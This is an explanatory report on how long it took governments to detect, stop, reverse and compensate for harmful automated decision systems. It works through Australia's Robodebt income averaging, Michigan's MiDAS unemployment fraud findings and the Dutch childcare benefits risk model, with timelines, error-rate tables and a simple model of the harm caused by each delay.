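# How long it took to detect and reverse harmful automated public decision systems

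## What counts as detecting, stopping and reversing a harmful system

An automated decision system is software that makes, or largely determines, an official decision about a person. Governments use them to pay benefits, search for fraud, raise debts and award exam grades. Some have produced wrong decisions about tens of thousands of people, and some of those continued to do so for years. How long a failure lasted depends on whether one counts to the day an official first saw the problem, the day a minister admitted it, the day the software stopped, or the day the last person got their money back.

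The software is often quite simple. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide for Australian federal agencies, *Automated Decision-making* (2025), applies the term to everything from a payment formula set out in legislation to machine learning, where a program works out its own rules from past data. Most Australian federal systems are at the formula end of that range, according to the Attorney-General's Department, as quoted in the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner's review, *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*.

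The software does not need to make the final decision, either. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes systems that only give an official a score or a summary. It excludes plain calculation, such as applying an age limit set out in regulations, because that involves no judgement. This exclusion needs some care, because one of the most damaging systems so far did little more than divide a number by 26.

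### Averages, matches, scores and grades

That system was Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering benefit overpayments. The division by 26 is income averaging, which spreads a yearly or quarterly income evenly over shorter periods, as if the person had earned it at a constant rate. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on six people involved in the scheme, describes the process. The software took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year and compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight. Where the average was higher, the agency invited the person to show that they had not under-reported. If they failed to, it demanded money back.

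A person might earn A$26,000 between July and December, lose the job, and truthfully report no income while claiming benefits from January to June. Averaging assigns A$1,000 of earnings to every fortnight of the year, which makes the person's 13 truthful reports appear false.

Data matching compares two sets of official records to find people whose entries disagree. Britain's tax authority, for example, compared travel records with Child Benefit claims. Robodebt also matched data, but combined it with averaging. Risk scoring gives each person or claim a number for how likely it is that something is wrong, and officials look at the high numbers first. The Dutch tax authority did this with childcare benefits. Michigan's unemployment agency automated the fraud assessment itself. Statistical grading estimates the mark a student would have got in an exam from other data, such as the school's past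 results. When the pandemic prevented exams in 2020, England used a centrally developed algorithm to assign grades (Redden and Grant, *Learning from cancelled systems*).

A false positive is a person whom the system wrongly flags or accuses. Even a program that seems accurate can produce many of them. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 claimants are cheating, and a program catches 900 of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the 99,000 honest claimants, or 1,980 people. Of the 2,880 people who get a letter, about 69% have done nothing wrong. An agency that reports the 2% and an advocate who reports the 69% are describing the same program, but the 69% is the figure that matters to people who get a letter.

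What happens after the letter depends on who bears the burden of proof, the authority or the person accused. Robodebt in effect shifted it from the authority to the recipient. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* explains that recipients had to disprove the debt, often with bank statements and payslips going back several years, although the department had the power to compel those documents itself. As well as affecting fairness, this makes errors harder to detect. The agency's figures count a person who has lost the payslips, or never saw the letter, as a debtor, exactly like one who really owes the money, so the figures can look fine even when most of the debts are wrong.

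### Six dates

At least six dates matter in the history of a harmful system, and they can be years apart, so "time to detection" is not a single number.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Start | The agency makes its first live decisions with the system, pilots included |
| First warning | The first documented sign that the decisions are, or will be, wrong or unlawful reaches the responsible body |
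| Acknowledgement | The responsible body, a court or a watchdog states that decisions were wrong or unlawful |
| Stop | From this date the agency makes no new decisions of the harmful kind |
| Reversal | The agency withdraws the decisions it has already made and returns money, benefits or grades |
| Redress | The state compensates people for the further damage that the wrong decisions caused |

Sources can disagree even about when a system started. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), a survey of cancelled systems, dates Robodebt from 2016. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the 2023 report of the public inquiry, begins with a pilot in April 2015. The pilot is the better choice because a trial on real people can harm them. Under the Canadian guide, too, a pilot is live once its outputs feed into decisions about actual clients.

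The first warning came in November 2014, before the scheme started, when the Department of Social Services received legal advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*. A different department, Human Services, was developing the scheme, but both departments served the same government, so this split should not make the government's detection date later. Outsiders had much less information. Professor Whiteford, an academic who later analysed the scheme's data, recalls in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* that he warned about averaging in 2017 and thought at the time "they can't possibly have done that".

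The time to detection, measured from the start of the pilot, depends on which event counts as detection. The legal advice came five months before the pilot began. Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, about twenty months after the start, and the government gave up raising debts on averaged income alone in November 2019, after four years and seven months. The gaps between these dates are more informative than any single total. If years pass before the first warning, the fault was probably hard to see or nobody was looking, whereas a delay of years between the first warning and the acknowledgement is due to how the institution responded, since somebody had already seen the fault.

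The later dates are also easy to misjudge. Watchdogs can be wrong. The National Anti-Corruption Commission recounts that in April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that Robodebt was operating consistently with the law. A pause does not count as a stop if the same kind of decision resumes afterwards, as happened after the department paused Robodebt in January 2017.

Stopping a system does not help people who already have a debt. Undoing old decisions is separate work, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman now tells agencies to plan it before they switch a system on. The options in its guide range from suspending the decisions, to reviewing and remaking them one at a time, to waiving them in bulk. Case-by-case review is slow. A bulk waiver is quick, but an agency may be reluctant to use it because it also forgives people who did owe money. Reversal returns the money the agency took, while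 redress compensates people for what happened because they didn't have it, such as an eviction or an expensive loan. Both usually take months or years, so the first and last payments have separate dates.

### Counting the harm

Some simple arithmetic shows what each delay costs. Suppose a system issues *n* decisions a week, a share *e* of them wrong, for *W* weeks, and the agency reverses all the wrong ones together *R* weeks after the stop. That makes *n* × *e* × *W* wrong decisions. The earliest of them stand for about *W* + *R* weeks and the latest for about *R*, so the average is *W*/2 + *R*. Multiplying the number of wrong decisions by their average life gives

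harm in person-weeks ≈ *n* × *e* × (*W*²/2 + *W* × *R*)

where one person-week is one person living under one wrong decision for one week. Take 1,000 decisions a week, 40% of them wrong, 30 weeks of running and a 50-week wait for reversal.

| | *W* | *R* | Wrong decisions | Average weeks each stands | Person-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 30 | 50 | 12,000 | 65 | 780,000 |
| Half the running time | 15 | 50 | 6,000 | 57.5 | 345,000 |
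| Half the wait for reversal | 30 | 25 | 12,000 | 40 | 480,000 |

Halving the running time cuts the harm by 56%, and halving the wait cuts it by 38%. Running time matters more because each extra week creates new victims and also keeps the existing ones waiting. In the base case, one more week of running adds about 32,000 person-weeks of harm, and one more week of waiting adds 12,000. Even so, 600,000 of the 780,000 person-weeks fall after the agency switches off the software.

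The formula reasonably leaves out the first warning, since a warning that nobody acts on doesn't reduce the harm. But it can still be used to calculate how much of the harm was avoidable. If a warning arrives in week 6 and the agency stops the system at once but still needs 50 weeks to reverse the decisions, the total is 127,200 person-weeks. The other 652,800 person-weeks in the base case result from running the system after the warning.

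This measure is crude. It gives a week without rent money the same weight as a week with the wrong exam grade. It also weights every week equally, though a corrected grade helps much less once the university places have gone. It assumes a constant flow of decisions and a constant error rate, whereas agencies often begin with a pilot and expand. Some people win an appeal early, which lowers the true total, while *R* has no end for people whose cases are never reopened. The count also stops at reversal, so it omits everything that redress is meant to cover.

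### Which cases come to light

A harmful system has detection and reversal dates only if somebody discovered the harm. Redden and colleagues identified 61 systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned, 31 of them after use. Investigative or critical press coverage played a part in 17 of those 31 cancellations, and 18 resulted from a government review or a legal challenge. The team had no government registers to consult, so it relied on experts, press reports and public documents, and would probably have missed systems that agencies dropped quietly.

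Public information about automated decision systems is still limited. In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) searched the websites of 23 Australian agencies that have legal authority to automate decisions. Four disclosed that they did so, and outside sources suggested that two more did. The reviewers could not tell whether the other 17 used their authority. FST Media reports that the state ombudsman has mapped 275 systems in use or planned in New South Wales alone.

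An average over the famous cases is a poor estimate of how long detection usually takes, and it is hard to say whether it is too high or too low. Errors that an agency catches and fixes within a week rarely become scandals, so the known cases may be slower than the typical one. But harmful systems that are still running have no end date yet, and including them would raise the average.

The available dates come largely from inquiries, which were conducted with the outcome already known. The Robodebt Royal Commission had so little direct evidence that it reconstructed events from emails, briefs and other documents. When the National Anti-Corruption Commission went over part of the same ground, it found the situation less clear than the Royal Commission had. Officers had long averaged incomes by hand as a last resort, and the Anti-Corruption Commission accepted, as the Royal Commission had,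 that two officials honestly believed the software changed nothing in principle. It also found that two other people had deliberately misled colleagues or the Ombudsman. It quoted a judge who held that ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable, but that proving they actually knew the system was unlawful was "quite another thing". The date of a first warning therefore records when the warning arrived, not when anyone believed it.

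It is also harder to say how much of the harm the software caused because officers had averaged by hand before Robodebt. They normally looked for records from third parties first. Under Robodebt nobody did, and the average applied by default to people who failed to respond. The bad assumption predated the program, but automation removed the search that had limited its effect and applied it in bulk. The Commonwealth Ombudsman warns that one design error in an automated system can produce a very large number of wrong decisions. An algorithm that sets exam grades plays a bigger part than Robodebt's software did. A risk score that only selects which files an official opens formally plays a smaller part, but a busy official may simply accept the score.

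## Michigan's unemployment fraud system, 2013 to 2024

From October 2013 to August 2015, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) could flag a discrepancy in an unemployment claim, record a finding of fraud, set the penalty and begin collecting the money before anyone at the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency had looked at the case.

Michigan bought the MiDAS system because its unemployment agency had been missing overpayments and fraud. In March 2011 the state's auditor general put the cost at about $260 million, as Michigan Public (2011) reported. Auditors thought staff were too hesitant to accuse claimants, according to Bridge Michigan. The state also owed the federal government almost $4 billion that it had borrowed to pay benefits during the recession. In its 2010 request for bids, the state made lower operating costs the priority. In 2013, the year MiDAS started, the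 governor signed a budget that cut more than 500 of the agency's staff.

### From a discrepancy to a seized tax refund

Unemployment benefits cover particular weeks, but employers often reported wages only as a quarterly total. To compare the two, the agency averaged the wages over the whole quarter, much as Robodebt later did with a year's income. Someone who worked for the first four weeks of a quarter and truthfully claimed benefits for the other nine would appear to have earned wages in all thirteen.

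When MiDAS went live, it also checked six years of old claims, some from as early as 2007, according to Michigan Public's *State falsely penalizes thousands for unemployment benefits fraud* (2017). People could therefore face questions about a few weeks of work long after they had thrown away the payslips.

The next step was a questionnaire, best described in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), where the judges took the plaintiffs' allegations as true to decide whether they had a case. The plaintiffs said the agency sent the questionnaire only to the claimant's online account, with no letter or email alerting them. People who had stopped receiving benefits had little reason to log in. The questionnaire didn't explain what the agency suspected, and claimants had little time to answer. Federal law requires that people get 60 days to present evidence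 before a state takes a fraud debt out of their federal tax refund, and the plaintiffs said MiDAS allowed less.

Bridge Michigan found from court records and legislative testimony that a claimant who had made a mistake could also be accused of fraud for choosing the answer "I needed the money" from a multiple-choice menu. This could still happen in March 2020.

Claimants who did not answer the questionnaire lost by default on two determinations: that they had not been eligible for the money, and that they had misled the agency on purpose. The second carried a penalty of up to four times the original amount, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), so a disputed $2,500 could become $12,500 before interest. State law allowed 30 days to ask for a hearing, but somebody who had missed the questionnaire could easily miss the determinations too. The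 agency then garnished wages and intercepted tax refunds. David Vela, whose notice went to the wrong address, faced a claim for more than $25,000 and worked 12-hour days while the state took money from his pay, as he recalled in Michigan Public's *State says it will pay $20 million to people wrongly accused*.

Even people who did respond could lose money. Grant Bauserman, the lead plaintiff in the Bauserman case, had collected benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. On 3 December 2014 the agency told him that he had been ineligible, had misled it and owed $19,910. He protested on time through the agency's website, but the agency still took his tax refund on 16 June 2015. It declared its findings "null and void" on 30 September, three weeks after he sued, and then returned the money.

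Teddy Broe, another plaintiff, had missed the notices because he no longer used his online account. He wrote to the agency in April 2015 to contest a debt of more than $8,000. It took his tax refunds in May. It rejected his appeal as too late, then reconsidered and cleared him in November, almost 16 months after the original finding.

### Why it took 22 months to stop

Few people accused of fraud appealed, so the agency got little of the warning that appeals would normally give about thousands of wrong decisions. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) lists 4,955 fraud cases from the period that ended in an appeal and 62,784 penalties that nobody appealed, an appeal rate of about 7%. This was partly because the agency failed to notify accused people properly in 2014, so they could not appeal in time,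 as the auditor general found in April 2016, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

Judges affirmed only 8% of the fraud findings that came before them at hearings, according to an earlier auditor general's report, dated 5 February 2016. The backlog of appeals of all kinds peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015. Deb Fragel, an advocate who represented claimants at hearings, told FOX 17 that the audit confirmed "what we were trying to tell the agency the whole time".

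This makes the first warning hard to date. It seems to have reached the agency as separate lost cases and complaints, each of which could pass for an isolated mistake. But by the spring of 2015 there were many signs of a problem. The accusations were often too vague to defend. Administrative law judge Stephen Goldstein threw out all the agency's allegations against Daniel Di Gregorio because the agency had not specified what he was supposed to have done. Di Gregorio said that letters accusing him of fraud kept coming afterwards, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Ruling awaited on class-action suit against UI Agency*.

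Meanwhile, the financial results looked excellent. Bridge Michigan reports that the state recovered $63 million in overpayments in its first quarter using MiDAS, up from $31 million the quarter before. The $63 million included money collected on wrong findings. According to MIRS's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017), the agency's penalty and interest fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years. The state drew on that money for its budget.

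MiDAS may not account for all of this growth. The four-year period ended in 2015, so it began well before the system did, and a 2011 law had already toughened the penalties. Because of the income, the agency had no financial reason to look for errors, and after the staff cuts it had fewer people to do so. The income does not prove that anyone kept a faulty system running for the money.

The agency stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings in August 2015, about 22 months after they began and before it acknowledged the problems. The auditor general's report followed six months later, and the agency said it agreed with the findings "in general" and had already begun to act on most of the recommendations. In April 2016 the auditor general said the agency still needed to explain its accusations better and gather more information before finding fraud, according to FOX 17's *New state audit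 highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

### Error rates of 93%, 85% and 44%

Several error rates for MiDAS are in circulation. They look contradictory mainly because they describe different groups of cases.

| Announced | Cases in the sample | Number | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Findings by the computer alone, first batch | 22,427 | 93% |
| May 2017 | Computer-identified cases with some staff involvement, interim count | 14,454 | 47.5% |
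| August 2017 | Findings by the computer alone, without an appeal | 40,195 | 85% |
| August 2017 | Cases the computer started and an investigator then handled, without an appeal | 22,589 | 44% |

The widely cited 93% is the share of fraud findings that agency staff overturned in their first review. They overturned 20,965 and upheld 1,462, Associated Press (2017) reported. A separate figure, 92%, is the share of appealed fraud findings that judges did not affirm, which includes cases they dismissed, modified or sent back to the agency. Judges also sided with the agency in only 21% of non-fraud cases, so its poor record at hearings was not limited to fraud.

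The 85% figure is the better estimate of the computer's error rate when it worked alone, since it covers all the unappealed findings of that kind. The 40,195 cases probably include the first batch. If so, the agency reversed about 74% of the rest, and applying the first batch's 93% rate to the whole period somewhat overstates the error rate.

Human involvement probably reduced errors, but the 44% error rate among cases with staff involvement is weak evidence that it halved them. Nothing suggests that the agency sent cases to investigators at random, and those it sent may have had more evidence behind them. The agency also seems to have changed how it separated the two groups, because it reported roughly 28,000 cases with staff involvement in May and 22,589 in August.

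The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the reasons for reversing the 6,872 findings with staff involvement that the agency had overturned by May. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed. The agency reversed another 15% after it managed to reach the claimant and learned something new, and 7.5% because of information that had arrived after the decision and was already in the file.

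Without the averaging cases, the reversal rate in that sample drops from 47.5% to about 13%. Most of the errors in the cases with staff involvement therefore came from averaging, a rule that the agency itself accepted. An investigator who checks one file at a time may well find a missing document or telephone the claimant, but has no particular reason to question how the whole agency calculates a week's wages.

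The state's main defence, which the agency gave in August 2017, was that in most of the reversed cases people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. A reversal therefore doesn't show that a person owed nothing. But the defence doesn't justify the fraud findings, because intent was what separated an ordinary repayment from a ruinous penalty.

The defence also fits poorly with the agency's own figures from May. If averaging explained 72% of the reversals with staff involvement, it must have been much rarer among the fully automated ones for the August statement to be true. An averaging reversal also shows very little about what the person owed, because the agency reversed those cases unless the employer supplied weekly wages, which employers were often unwilling to do. Some of these claimants had presumably been overpaid and others had not, but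 the agency no longer had the evidence to tell which.

Some errors were unrelated to averaging. A claimant named Kester had correctly reported quitting his job in August 2013, and at his hearing the agency conceded that he had committed no fraud. Government Technology points out that MiDAS could not have reached its finding of fraud if it had had access to that report. Wanda Stokes, the official in charge of repairing the agency, would not say whether the software was faulty or the state had used it badly.

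### Refunds and the federal settlement

Michigan congressman Sander Levin pressed for a review of the old findings, and the federal government could have withheld $100 million if the state refused, according to WDET's *Feds say Michigan Must Reopen Unemployment Fraud Cases*. By December 2016 the agency had repaid $5.4 million to 2,571 people. In January 2017 it extended the review to cases with some staff involvement, and its director lost her post.

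A federal lawsuit by the United Auto Workers, the Sugar Law Center in Detroit and several claimants ended at the start of February 2017, 18 months after the computer made its last fraud finding on its own. Under the settlement, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency was to stop collecting from people who had received fraud findings in the relevant period, as InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reported. The agency also agreed to send fraud determinations by post as well as email, obtain wage records that it could assign to a particular week, and hold off collecting while an appeal was pending. In the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), officials described these terms as formalizing what the agency had been doing since 2015.

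In July 2017 the state dropped criminal charges against 186 people, WKAR (2017) reported. The full review ended on 11 August, two years after the stop. The agency had reversed 43,928 of 62,784 findings, or 70%, and was refunding $20.8 million. That is less than $500 per reversed case, which seems very little beside debts of $8,000 or $25,000, partly because the agency had often not collected anything yet. In the May sample it owed a refund in only 13% of the reversed cases. In the rest, reversal cancelled a debt and a fraud record that people had lived with for years.

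A few people waited much longer. About 500 had still not claimed their refunds in February 2019, according to the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019). Felicia Christian had drawn $2,500 in benefits in late 2014 before the system accused her of fraud and put her debt at nearly $100,000. Judges cleared her in a series of appeals in 2018 and 2019. When she lost her job again in the pandemic, the agency began taking nearly $300 from her benefits every two weeks to collect what it said was an outstanding debt of almost $2,600. Bridge Michigan reported her case in July 2020, five years after the stop.

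Refunds also did not cover most of the damage. Democrats in the state legislature complained that the refunds excluded late-payment charges and court costs. In *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, Carr describes foreclosures, repossessed cars, bankruptcies and people who kept failing credit checks long after their cases had closed.

### The deadline that excluded most of the accused

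Compensation for that further damage depended on *Bauserman*, the class action filed in Michigan's Court of Claims on 9 September 2015. The state first argued that there was nothing to sue over because the system had worked. It said Bauserman had appealed, the agency had reconsidered, and he had his money back. This argument is hard to accept because the agency seized his refund six months after he had protested and cleared him only after he went to court.

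The agency's more effective argument was that the plaintiffs had sued too late. Claimants had six months to bring a claim against the state, and the parties disagreed about when that period began. In July 2017 the Court of Appeals sided with the agency. If the six months began with the agency's finding, Bauserman's deadline was 3 June 2015, 13 days before the state took anything from him.

The Michigan Supreme Court rejected that reading in April 2019. It held that the harm was the loss of property without a fair hearing, so the six-month period began when the state first took a person's money. The lawsuit could continue, but without anyone whose first loss came before 9 March 2015, six months before the filing date. This excluded the third named plaintiff, Karl Williams. Those who first lost money during MiDAS's first 17 months had generally waited longest, but they could only get their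 money back, not damages.

The state continued to dispute whether people could claim damages at all. Dana Nessel, who became attorney general during the case, had called the agency's conduct an "egregious act" in her 2018 campaign, yet her office appealed to the Supreme Court. On 26 July 2022 the court ruled 4–3 against the state. The majority said that a right nobody can enforce is not really a right, and held that people can claim money for a violation of Michigan's constitution unless the constitution gives another branch of government the job of enforcing the right or another branch has already provided an adequate remedy. The unemployment statute provided no such remedy for people who objected to how the agency had used MiDAS to take their property.

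Two of the dissenting judges thought only the legislature could create a claim for damages, though courts could still order officials to stop violating the constitution. The third would have kept an older multi-factor test and denied damages under it. None of the seven judges ruled on whether the allegations were true, and the case never went to trial.

In October 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million. To qualify, a person needed a fraud finding made by the computer alone and a first seizure on or after 9 March 2015, according to the State of Michigan (2023). The first condition excluded people whose cases an investigator had touched, even though the agency had reversed 44% of those findings. The Detroit Free Press' *Court OKs $20M settlement in unemployment false fraud suit* (2023) reported that lawyers for the two sides listed about 8,100 eligible people, out of some 40,000 accused.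 The 40,000 figure undercounts the accused, because the full review covered 49,910 people. It is close to the number whose findings the agency eventually reversed.

Eligible people still had to register and file a claim by April 2023. About 3,200 took part, according to Bridge Michigan. That is 40% of the list and roughly 8% of the 40,000. The $20 million settlement averages $6,250 each before legal fees. Their lawyer, Michael Pitt, said they would all recover more than they had lost, with substantial extra payments for those who had suffered a traumatic event because of the accusation. Judge Douglas Shapiro gave final approval on 29 January 2024, more than ten years after the automated fraud findings began and nearly eight and a half years after they stopped. He congratulated the lawyers on full compensation for everyone they could represent "given the limitations" set by the Supreme Court,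 according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024).

### MiDAS after the scandal

After the lawsuit, the agency still used MiDAS to handle claims, though it had ended the automated fraud findings. When the pandemic reached Michigan in 2020, the system flagged 540,000 of 1.7 million claims for possible fraud. Staff now had to review every accusation, so the flags did not lead to penalties by default, but they did freeze payments for weeks or months. Steve Gray, who was running the agency by 2020, had earlier helped to expose the false findings as an advocate for claimants. He defended the freeze as a response to real criminal rings but conceded that the system needed an overhaul.

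The state signed a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte in April 2023 to replace MiDAS and its online portal, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *New, modern computer system coming to UIA with Deloitte contract signing* (2023). Officials expected the new system to be fully working by 2025. The part for employers' taxes was due to open on 23 February 2026, according to the agency's *UIA closed 3 days next week for Presidents Day and system upgrade* (2026). Briscoe's *Michigan unemployment service to be down for a week beginning Monday afternoon* (2026) reported that in November the agency closed its offices, website and phone lines for a week so that staff could move current and historical claimant records to the new system.

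The new system, MiUI, fully replaced MiDAS on 9 November 2026, according to *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* (Briscoe, 2026). That was 13 years after MiDAS started and more than 11 years after its last fully automated fraud finding. State leaders say they want MiUI to automate standard procedures so that staff have more time for complicated claims.

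## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: from the first warnings to the stop, 2013 to 2020

In the Netherlands, a computer model only picked out benefit applications for officials to check, unlike the Michigan system, which accused people of fraud by itself. The Dutch officials then demanded money from thousands of parents under a rule that was older than the model, and the country's highest administrative court allowed this for years. The fullest account is *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives committee that questioned ministers and senior officials under oath.

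Childcare allowance covers part of what working parents spend on childcare. The tax authority pays it in advance, and parents pay the rest, called the personal contribution. Parents on low incomes get the most, so they had the most to lose if the authority reclaimed the money. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises the government on bills and also includes the highest administrative court, recommended a hardship clause for extreme cases. The government refused, arguing in effect that the benefits service had to work mechanically and that exceptions would disrupt it.

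### How a missing €190 could cost thousands

In 2009 the tax authority was investigating agencies that offered "free" childcare, meaning that parents did not pay their contribution. It asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, whether it could set these parents' allowance at zero. He advised reducing the allowance and assessing each case individually, though he thought that setting it at zero was also "arguable". The authority chose zero, and later did the same for administrative errors such as a missing signature. Under this all-or-nothing approach, a parent had to repay the whole year's allowance for a single fault.

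In a case that the court decided in 2018, a parent had paid all but €190 of a childcare bill of €17,062. The judges held that the parent had no right to any allowance. Suppose the allowance had covered 80% of that bill, or €13,650. The parent's own share would have been €3,412, of which they had paid €3,222. The authority could have responded in three ways:

| Response | Parent repays |
|---|---|
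| Reclaim the unpaid contribution | €190 |
| Pay 80% of the costs that the parent could prove | €152 |
| All or nothing | €13,650 |

The all-or-nothing debt is 72 times the missing amount. The authority defended this as deterrence, since parents who stood to lose only the overstated part of their costs might overstate them and hope nobody checked. That is a fair argument for some penalty, but not for making it largest for the poorest parents or for imposing it over a clerical mistake.

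A parent who couldn't repay at once could ask for a personal payment plan, with instalments based on what they could afford. The authority refused these plans to anyone it considered guilty of malice or gross negligence. Those parents had to repay everything in 24 equal instalments, €569 a month in the example, or risk losing their car or home. Between 2012 and 2019 the authority applied this label to some 25,000 to 35,000 people. One common reason was that a parent had reported the end of childcare late. In February 2016 an official memo proposed labelling everyone who owed more than €3,000, without any check, to clear 7,000 requests for payment plans. It is unclear whether anyone carried out the proposal.

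The finance ministry later checked a random sample of the labels and found 94% unjustified by the standards of 2020. That figure includes cases in which officials had failed to record their reasons or to tell the parent what they were, so it doesn't mean that 94% of the people had done nothing wrong.

### Stopping a whole group at once

In the spring of 2013, the Dutch media exposed a Bulgarian gang that had used fake addresses to collect housing and healthcare benefits. The fraud did not involve childcare benefits, but the state secretary for finance, Frans Weekers, told the benefits staff in person that enough was enough. The benefits department received €25 million for extra checks and had to recoup that sum every year by reducing wrongful payments. In August 2013, senior tax officials set up a special team, known by its Dutch initials, CAF, to catch the organisers of fraud, such as crooked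 childcare agencies.

The team's work hardly ever led to the prosecution of an agency. More often, the authority stopped the allowance of every parent who used the agency, then asked them all for a large number of documents. Officials assumed, with no figures to support it, that 80% of the parents in such a group were "bad" and 20% "good". In February 2014 the head of the tax authority accepted the approach, and his management team decided to tell politicians about the problem of the 20%. The item stayed on the management team's list of action points for a long time and then disappeared.

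The best-known group of parents used a childminding agency called Dadim. The municipal health service had reported concerns about it in 2011, and in late 2013 investigators visited sixteen of its childminders. On 10 April 2014 the authority decided to stop the allowances of about 302 parents, more than a month before anyone inspected the agency's books. After that inspection, tax investigators and prosecutors found no evidence of fraud at Dadim. The authority still confirmed the stop for nearly all the parents and demanded back what it had paid them for 2012, 2013 and 2014.

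### What the risk model did

From April 2013 the authority ran a risk-scoring model every month before it paid out housing and childcare benefits. The model was trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications and used several dozen indicators. Officials held back payment on the applications with the highest scores, checked them by hand and decided what each applicant was entitled to. The model did not set anyone's allowance at zero, label anyone malicious or calculate a debt.

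A high score could still do a lot of harm. An official who checked an application could ask for extra documents, and the more documents a parent had to produce, the more likely one of them was to have a fault. Under the all-or-nothing approach, a single fault was enough for the parent to lose the entire benefit.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, investigated how the tax authority used applicants' nationality. It concluded in July 2020 that the model's use of an indicator for Dutch citizenship had been improper and discriminatory from at least March 2016 to October 2018. It also objected to the data on Dutch citizens' second nationalities. According to Computable, the tax authority should have erased this data in January 2014 but continued to keep and use it.

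News reports, such as Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), tend to describe dual nationality as the risk factor. The model's indicator was slightly different, and somebody with a Dutch and a Moroccan passport would presumably count as Dutch under it. Neither finding shows how many people the model selected because of their nationality, since it combined nationality with dozens of other indicators.

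In 2016, a childminding agency in Eindhoven discovered that the tax authority kept a spreadsheet of parents' second nationalities, Nextens reported. The data protection authority opened its investigation more than two years later, on 25 April 2019, and by September it was demanding overdue answers, according to an internal memo from the Ministerie van Financiën, *Reactie op verzoek om inlichtingen inzake onderzoek Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens naar Belastingdienst/Toeslagen* (2019). The data protection authority's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, complained that the tax authority had misled his staff several times, according to Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*.

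### How far the algorithm was to blame

Some academic accounts of the scandal describe an algorithm-based anti-fraud policy that wrongly treated about 26,000 people as deliberate frauds. There are decent grounds for emphasizing the software this much. The authority used the model for more than six years, and the nationality finding concerns the model directly. The group investigations were also linked to risk selection. In February 2014 senior officials decided to add the CAF files to the sources used for risk selection, so parents whom the authority had once investigated as a group may have been more likely to be checked again.

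Some evidence supports the view that law and policy were mainly to blame. The all-or-nothing approach began in 2009, four years before the model. The Dadim case started with a tip from a health inspector, and officials chose to stop benefits for the whole group. *Unprecedented injustice* blames ministers, officials, legislators and judges, and discusses the model in only a few paragraphs. That brief coverage is weak evidence, however, because the committee's remit excluded blacklists and risk profiles that used nationality.

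*Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and justice", 2024), the report of a second parliamentary inquiry by the House of Representatives, found that risk-based checks had violated the rights to privacy and equal treatment, and that officials had made things worse by sharing unsubstantiated risk scores. It treated this as one of several causes, along with bad laws, budget cuts and the failure of the courts.

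The all-or-nothing approach probably did more harm than the model. The Dadim parents would have lost everything even if the model had not existed, whereas a parent whom the model wrongly picked would, without the all-or-nothing approach, have waited for a payment and perhaps had to repay €190. It is much harder to say how many people the model sent into the system. The group investigations known by August 2019 covered about 8,700 parents, including those at Dadim, but the authority had labelled at least 25,000 people malicious or grossly negligent, so most of them must have come to its attention through the model or ordinary checks. Discrimination is also wrong in itself, even where an official later reached the right decision.

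### Warnings that came one agency at a time

Ministers heard about the all-or-nothing approach repeatedly from 2012 on. The House of Representatives traced what they did about it.

| Date | Warning | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2012 | The head of the tax authority tells Weekers that many parents at one agency may have to repay about a normal year's salary | Weekers prefers to reclaim only the unpaid contributions, then gives way after a court ruling |
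| August 2013 | Officials tell Lodewijk Asscher, the minister for social affairs, that many of them find full repayment very harsh on parents who did not know the rules | Asscher wants parents to get better information |
| December 2013 to June 2014 | Parents write to Asscher about debts of between €8,000 and more than €30,000 | He answers that he cannot act in individual cases |
| December 2014 | The tax authority proposes a change in the law, so that parents would repay only their missing contribution | Asscher's officials refuse in January 2015 |
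| January 2016 | Eric Wiebes, Weekers's successor, notes that it would be reasonable to reclaim only the contributions | Officials persuade him that the parents are malicious |

Asscher's ministry made the rules for childcare allowance and the finance ministry carried them out, so each could treat the problem as the other's responsibility. Wiebes had promised to call Asscher if the officials could not agree on the 2014 proposal. Nobody told Wiebes that they had not agreed, so he never called, and Asscher says he never saw the proposal. In September 2014, the managers of the benefits department had decided on their own to allow repayments in proportion to the fault. They confirmed the decision in February 2015, but it is unclear what happened to it after that.

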